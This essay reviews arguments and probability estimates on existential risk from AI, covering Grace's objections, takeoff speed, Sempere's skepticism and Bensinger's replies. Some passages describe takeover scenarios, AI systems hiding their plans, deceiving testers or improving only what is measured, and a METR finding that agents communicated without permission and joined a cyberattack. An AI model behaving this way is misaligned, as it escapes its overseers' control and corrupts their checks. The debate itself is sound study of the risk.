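Jenner and Treutlein answered that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It employs a small part of the population, and its employees want different things and coordinate badly. Forum commenters added that employees can refuse to do something terrible and that large conspiracies leak. Grace had anticipated such answers and said that the argument should then include these differences. She was right about the three-part version, which has no premise about how far a system can grow or how well its parts cooperate. Adding such premises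 fills the gap and gives skeptics two more claims to question.

Her other gaps are shorter:

- The pressures towards goal-directedness have limited strength, and nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.
- Many goals are short-term. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to gather resources for later. Jenner and Treutlein thought goals a few years ahead were dangerous enough, since an AI might take over within one year.
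- People using AI tools may do nearly as well as independent AI agents on large, important tasks.
- Owners may avoid systems whose values they cannot check, even if those systems perform well.
- Some tasks leave little room to beat humans, such as tic-tac-toe or forecasting the weather far ahead. Soares cited ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, as proof that better thinking could unlock enormous powers.
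- Money, allies and social standing may matter more than intelligence. Elephants do not rule gnats.
- AI may at first do only a small part of the world's thinking, and only a little of that may go towards seizing power.
- Words such as "control" and "power" are vague, and the worry may turn out to rest on a confusion.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Several of these gaps matter only if events move slowly. Grace pointed out that feedback loops run at very different speeds, so the loop pessimists often predict, in which AI builds better AI, need not be fast. Technology has long helped to improve technology without causing an explosion. She also doubted that AI would leap in ability just because a small change in the brain made humans far more capable than apes. Part of that change may have helped people communicate, and researchers might not find an equivalent just as AI reaches human level.

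The LessWrong reply that raised the problem of the single exception was a separate post on the points that decide the disagreement. It traced most of the gaps to takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff might take months or less, and a slow one might take years. The writer expected a fast takeoff, in which an AI that rewrites itself many times in quick succession would stop only when it found no more inconsistencies to fix, and so would end up close to a utility maximizer. It would also change the world so much that small errors in its values could become large. In a slow takeoff, buyers who care about trust would influence which systems survive, and Grace's pseudo-agents would be more plausible.

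This explains much of the disagreement, though a slow takeoff would not settle it. One of Jenner and Treutlein's main doubts was how much the extra time would help. People can correct faults they notice, but a system that deceives its testers, or improves only what they measure, might show no obvious fault until it was too late.

### Her pictures of the future, seen from 2026

For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if that gap mattered, so readers can check her essay against events, at least roughly.

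In one scenario, customers mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. By 2026, many customers wanted agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Grace had already noted in 2022 that goal-directed systems would appeal to buyers because they take over planning that a person would otherwise have to do. In the April 2026 essay *AI*, Grace wrote that people were scrambling to build agents, and that this made sense because an agent is worth much more than a set of tools that a person has to operate.

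The growth of agents supports the first part of the argument in its weak sense, but it doesn't show that they are maximizers. Another of Grace's scenarios has held up better. In it, many agents trade stocks, make films and run businesses, and they rarely do anything shocking.

Grace also imagined training that gives people roughly what they trained for. However, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated without permission and taken part in a cyberattack. This shows that developers can lose control of systems already in use, but not that the agents had lasting goals of their own or could have defeated a determined human response.

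In a fourth picture, AI does impressive work and humans keep the proceeds. This matches 2026 well, but it is weak evidence against doom because most pessimists expect the same thing until some system becomes able to take over.

### Grace's own estimate

Grace gave her own numerical estimate in early 2023, at an effective altruism conference in Oakland, California. In *Will AI end everything?*, she compared how much useful thinking, or "cognitive labor", would go towards bad futures with how much would go towards good ones. By doom she mainly meant humanity losing control of its long-term future.

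Grace guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents, that agents would use half of their effort for their own ends, and that half of agents would have bad goals. That would put 7% of all AI labor toward bad goals (0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5). She also guessed that agents would capture a fifth of the labor done by other systems and that half of this would go to bad goals, which adds another 7% and brings the average share to 14%. To estimate the chance that bad goals would receive more labor than good ones, she used a model with a range of values for each guess. This happened in 27% of the resulting worlds.

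She lowered this to about 18%, because agents with different bad goals would get in one another's way and humans would still own money and other resources. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%. She told the audience not to take the figure too seriously, since she might change it the next day. She also said she was probably biased towards thinking things would be fine.

*AI Probability Trees*, an interview published after the talk, gives her estimates for 2040:

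| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI can run a government department with a hundredth of the staff | 50% |
| AI agents control most resources, if so | 70% |
| The agents achieve their goals | 90% |
| Most of the resources they control serve bad goals | 50% |

These probabilities multiply to 15.75%. She also gave a 25% chance that policy delays AGI by ten years and thought such a delay would remove 30% of the danger, which lowers the total to about 15%. She first put the last step at 25%, then doubled it because the results looked too low. Her original figure would have given about 7%, so half of the final estimate came from her prior sense of what the answer should be.

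Grace, one of the forum's best-known skeptics, gave estimates close to the Future Fund's 15% and well above the 5% that her own survey found for the median researcher. She expected most of the danger to come from a slow loss of power. If there was no quick takeover, she saw perhaps an 80% chance that agents much smarter than people would eventually take all the power.

Grace's later writing gives more space to the case for worry. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents these arguments alongside several of her earlier objections, including the one about corporations. In May 2026, she recommended a podcast based on what she called "my case for AI x-risk" in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (Grace, 2026).

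In 2022 Grace knew of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence would eventually outweigh every other advantage, but her view has since changed. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), she argues that people who cannot compete with AI for jobs will not compete with it in politics or persuasion either. She writes that if powerful agents have agendas of their own, those agendas "will win out", perhaps through many small and familiar steps such as earning money and making alliances. She gives no probability that they will have such agendas.

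## Nuño Sempere's distrust of the arguments and the community

In January 2023, Nuño Sempere published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, explaining why risk estimates such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy. He questioned how far anyone should trust arguments that a small, like-minded community had produced and judged. He distrusted long chains of reasoning that rely on vague concepts, suspected that nobody had developed the best counterarguments, and thought social pressure was pushing people towards high estimates.

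Sempere also listed the weaknesses of his own post. He thought that putting a feeling into words can become a way of rationalizing it, so he wanted to give some weight to his unease apart from the reasons he found for it. He was reacting mainly to a worldview he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 from people around MIRI and LessWrong. He acknowledged that he had digested it badly and that perhaps nobody still held it.

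### What his 10% implies

Sempere estimated about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable to build by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. He put the chance of doom at about 10%. He thought that probabilities of 70 or 80% and above for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect".

Sempere gave no date for his 10% estimate of doom. If he also meant by 2070, and if doom requires the technology to be feasible by then, dividing the 10% by his 40% chance of feasibility gives a 25% chance of doom once the technology is feasible. Carlsmith's 2021 figures give 7.9% for the same probability. Sempere therefore seems to have thought the technology about three times as dangerous as Carlsmith did, and his total was low largely because he doubted that it would arrive.

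Sempere didn't think the exact probability of AI doom mattered much in practice. A lower estimate made him slightly more worried about other risks, including unknown ones, and more supportive of bunkers and other measures that protect against many kinds of disaster.

### Concepts older than the technology

MIRI began its work in the 2000s, before deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) came to dominate AI. Some of the arguments Sempere had absorbed seemed to assume something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable theory of its world and chooses the best action. Others seemed to assume a far stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb. He thought imagining such machines was a good way to discover possible failures but could not show which ones would happen.

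A powerful version of Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own heuristics, might want to dominate the world, hide its plans until it could win, and keep improving itself. Sempere thought that near-future systems might do none of these things by default. He expected some of the old worries to apply to deep learning but could not tell which, so he lowered his estimate of the risk somewhat.

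He also accepted that an AI of unlimited power would be very dangerous, and that continued progress would eventually produce AI far beyond human ability. But he doubted that the full danger would arrive with the first system to pass human level, because weaker forms of the danger might appear earlier and do less harm. A commenter connected this with Grace's suspicion that people who worry about AI treat any nonzero force as unlimited. Sempere thought AGI might resemble the industrial revolution, which changed the world enormously but in ways people could adapt to.

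Sempere gave an example from tax policy of reasoning that looks sound. Followers of the economist Henry George want governments to raise all their revenue by taxing the value of land. Owners cannot change the amount of land or the value of a bare site, so the tax should not distort their decisions. But somebody has to measure that value, and mistakes can bring the distortions back. Sempere thought similar problems were likely to spoil forecasts 10 or 30 years ahead.

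The longest reply came from Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI and wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger thought deep learning had raised the risk because it produces capable systems that nobody understands and gives developers few ways to control what happens inside them. He agreed that there might now be a few years between roughly human-level AI and anything much stronger, but he saw no specific way to use those years to prevent disaster. He thought the weakness of existing systems was only a reason to expect AGI later.

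In another reply, a commenter argued that a system that repeats the kinds of behavior its training rewarded seems safer than one that maximizes a formula nobody knows how to write, and gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of the safer kind. Bensinger answered that GPT-3 was not an AGI, so the fair comparison was between two AGIs, one built by each method. He was right about the comparison, but if researchers cannot see what goals a network has learned, they cannot be confident that those goals are safe or that they are deadly.

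When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the case for doom with explicit premises, Bensinger (2023) later replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people expect ruin because of many separate lines of evidence, not a single chain of argument. If so, one faulty step weakens the case less than Sempere feared. But Bensinger added that the most important evidence differs from person to person and is hard to put into words, which makes the case harder for outsiders to check.

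### The counterarguments nobody developed

Sempere particularly emphasized a selection effect on arguments. Someone who hears the case for AI doom and puts the chance at one in a million will probably not spend years writing about it. People who find the case convincing are more likely to stay, improve it and prepare answers to the usual objections. Newcomers who disagree then tend to lose the debate, whether or not they are right.

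One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 50 good arguments for doom and 100 against. The worried community has found all 50 of its arguments, while skeptics have found only 20 because nobody spent the time to find the other 80. Anyone who reads everything on the subject sees 50 arguments for doom and 20 against, although a complete search would have found 100 against. A single conversation can be even more one-sided, because each newcomer brings only a few objections and the other person has heard them before.

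Sempere quoted a discussion in which Samotsvety forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so its defenders can seem to have the better arguments whether or not God exists. The discussion also included a counterexample, the defenders of evolution, who compiled long lists of answers to creationists and were right. Winning most of the debates is therefore poor evidence that a view is true, though it isn't evidence against the view.

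Bensinger thought the effect was real but minor. People had argued about AI risk for decades, and he thought a one-sided search matters much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth. He also thought other groups had incentives to play down the danger. Machine-learning researchers greatly outnumbered people with a high p(doom) and had financial and social reasons to call their work safe. Academics wanted to sound respectable, and effective altruists in 2023 had most to gain from a medium estimate, which made them look concerned but not as strange as MIRI. MIRI had started out wanting to build AGI as fast as possible. According to Bensinger, its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy.

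Sempere answered that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its views, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue against them. Bensinger pointed to a list of reasons for optimism that he had published himself. He took Sempere to be suggesting that pessimists either avoided thinking about counterarguments or deliberately held them back. Sempere said he was assuming neither. He argued that a community can filter arguments even if every member is honest, and gave the example of medieval scholars, who produced many proofs of God without any conspiracy. He said he would still change his mind in response to experiments, mathematical proofs, very compelling arguments or his own observations, but that weak or fuzzy arguments would sway him much less.

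Bensinger's account is good evidence that MIRI did not adopt its views for money, but Sempere's argument was about who chooses to stay in the debate. Bensinger himself said that academics have a strong incentive to ignore the subject, which would leave good counterarguments undeveloped. Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach researchers who never joined the debate. The median answer in those surveys was about 5%, though many who gave it had probably thought little about the question.

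The selection effect alone does not justify a low estimate, because correcting for it moves people back towards wherever they started. In an invented example, someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and finds the published arguments strong enough to multiply those odds by 40, which gives 68%. If the person then decides that one-sided searching made the arguments look ten times too strong, the odds should rise only fourfold, to 17%. Someone who started at 50% would go from 98% to 80% after the same correction.

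### Social pressure and persuasion

Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often raised their estimates of AI risk. He suspected that leaders there treated high estimates as a mark of rationality, which rewarded people for accepting the arguments and finding more of them. He also thought that people taken out of their normal surroundings are more likely to accept unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. But their estimates could also have risen because they were already leaning towards the view before they moved, or because they met specialists who could explain the evidence.

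Bensinger thought the pressure outside the community to dismiss AI risk was stronger. An AI takeover sounds like science fiction, so he thought people needed time and discussion to weigh it properly. A commenter replied that the community might have learned to resist ordinary social pressure but still be vulnerable to it on the subject of AI.

Sempere alleged that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that he had taken part in, isolated participants in ways that made them easier to persuade. He also quoted a former CFAR cofounder, who alleged that its workshops secretly aimed to frighten people about AI and perhaps recruit them. After talking to an ESPR instructor, Sempere added that ESPR had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems. Bensinger had attended two CFAR workshops and thought neither was dishonest,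 but he found the cofounder's account realistic enough to want to hear from other early staff.

Distrust of the community came up again on the forum in December 2025, when Bouchard (2025) argued in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* that the movement had accepted poor evidence that AGI was close. Bouchard blamed much of this on LessWrong. One commenter replied that explaining how people came to hold a belief does not settle whether the best evidence supports it. Bouchard agreed that these were separate questions but thought both worth asking. The commenter's point also applies to Sempere's complaint. If social pressure persuaded many people, their agreement is weaker evidence, but the arguments they accepted could still be sound.

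### From a model's answer to a final estimate

Sempere distinguished the probability that a model gives from an all-things-considered probability, which also allows for the chance that the model is wrong. He had the weak impression that some of the most worried people skipped this second stage. The final estimate is an average of two risks:

*final estimate = (chance the model is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)*

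Suppose a model gives an 80% risk. Its user thinks the model has a 50% chance of being right, and that the risk is 5% if the model is wrong. The user's final estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%. The table varies these invented numbers.

| Chance the model is right | Risk if it is right | Risk if it is wrong | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
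| 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| 7% | 80% | 5% | about 10% |

Serious doubt about the model brings the estimate down from 80% to 42.5%. But to reach Sempere's 10%, the user would have to give the model only about a 1 in 15 chance of being right, even with a risk of just 5% if it is wrong. People who agree about the model's reliability can also reach quite different answers because they disagree about how dangerous AI would be if the model is wrong.

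Sempere suggested that Samotsvety ask about this remaining risk explicitly. He thought AI might turn out to be dangerous in a way nobody expected, which is a reason not to set the remaining risk near zero. Similarly, he preferred to split his credence between Soares's objection that Carlsmith's method was biased and the possibility that doom really does require several things to happen, though he leaned towards the second. Bensinger thought it was too strong to say that Soares had "debunked" the idea that doom is conjunctive, but he agreed that Soares and Yudkowsky had debunked the idea that multiplying the probabilities of stages is reliable in general.

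Sempere posted a short version on the discussion site The Motte, titled *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, and invited readers to tell him that he was "the crazy one". In a follow-up comment there, he concluded from his doubts that the specifics of how the risk would develop were "still up in the air". This conclusion is more modest than a 10% estimate, and his arguments support it better.

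Bensinger objected most sharply to the claim that 70% must be wrong. He was less sure about timing than about the overall danger, but he thought Sempere would have to be almost certain that nobody else had evidence strong enough to justify such a figure. He also said that people without his evidence should not necessarily share his estimate. Sempere had written "probably", which leaves some room for the possibility that someone else has such evidence. Someone who cannot examine Bensinger's evidence can reasonably stay well below 70% without calling him irrational.

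### Why so many people said 5%

A staff member of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that the post should change the minds of people already near 5%. The staff member found the pessimists' arguments fairly persuasive, arrived at a middling probability, and then lowered it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. Lowering estimates this way gives pessimists a reason to exaggerate, so that their listeners end up closer to what the pessimists believe. Another commenter saw no sign that this was happening.

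Another commenter suspected that people said 5% when they meant that they could not rule doom out. The factors involved are uncertain by orders of magnitude, so they expected some people to answer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, yet hardly anyone did. In March, Astral Codex Ten (2023) published a list of estimates that fits this complaint. The lowest was 2%, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, followed by 3% from the philosopher William MacAskill. The list put the average person working on alignment at about 30%. But it covered people who were already concerned about AI, and someone who put the risk at 0.1% would have had little reason to join them.

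An estimate of a few percent can also be a sensible response to very wide uncertainty. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%, the average is about 3.4%, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% possibility. The commenter's question is still worth answering, because someone who says 5% should be able to explain why they give the high-risk possibility that much weight.

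Other commenters argued about where an estimate should start. One reader recommended Quintin Pope, who had thought a lot about alignment and reached an estimate of about 5% from technical arguments. Another replied that whether 5% seems high or low depends on one's background assumptions. Optimists might start from the fact that important new technologies usually work as intended, and pessimists from the fact that inventors rarely foresee the long-term effects, as with social media, or the food industry and obesity.

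This commenter thought that a 5% chance of doom was like a 95% chance that AI would solve all the world's major problems. That goes too far, because humanity could still have serious problems and keep most of its potential. The first reader objected that two well-informed people should have converged whatever their starting assumptions, and that blaming those assumptions lets them avoid finding out why they disagree. But convergence needs evidence that clearly favors one side, and someone else in the thread noted that nobody can test an existential catastrophe by experiment. Starting assumptions can therefore still matter after years of study.

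### AGI sooner than he expected

In 2023 Sempere did not think AGI was particularly likely to arrive soon. This was a cautious view, since a commenter on his post cited a median forecast of 2041 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Bouchard reported that the site's date was 2033 in December 2025, and stressed that it had been 2030 earlier that year. If the 2041 and 2033 figures came from the same question, the forecast was still about eight years earlier than when Sempere wrote his post.

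In February 2026, organizers surveyed people attending a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimates were a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the results pointed out that people at such a meeting are selected for high concern about AI, and probably for short timelines too.

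These forecasts undermine Sempere's 40% chance that the technology will be feasible by 2070 more than they undermine his other doubts. If he raised that chance to 90% and kept the 25% risk of doom that his figures imply once the technology is feasible, his overall estimate of doom would rise from 10% to 22.5%. The 25% might also change, because an early arrival leaves less time for safety research, but existing systems give researchers something real to study.
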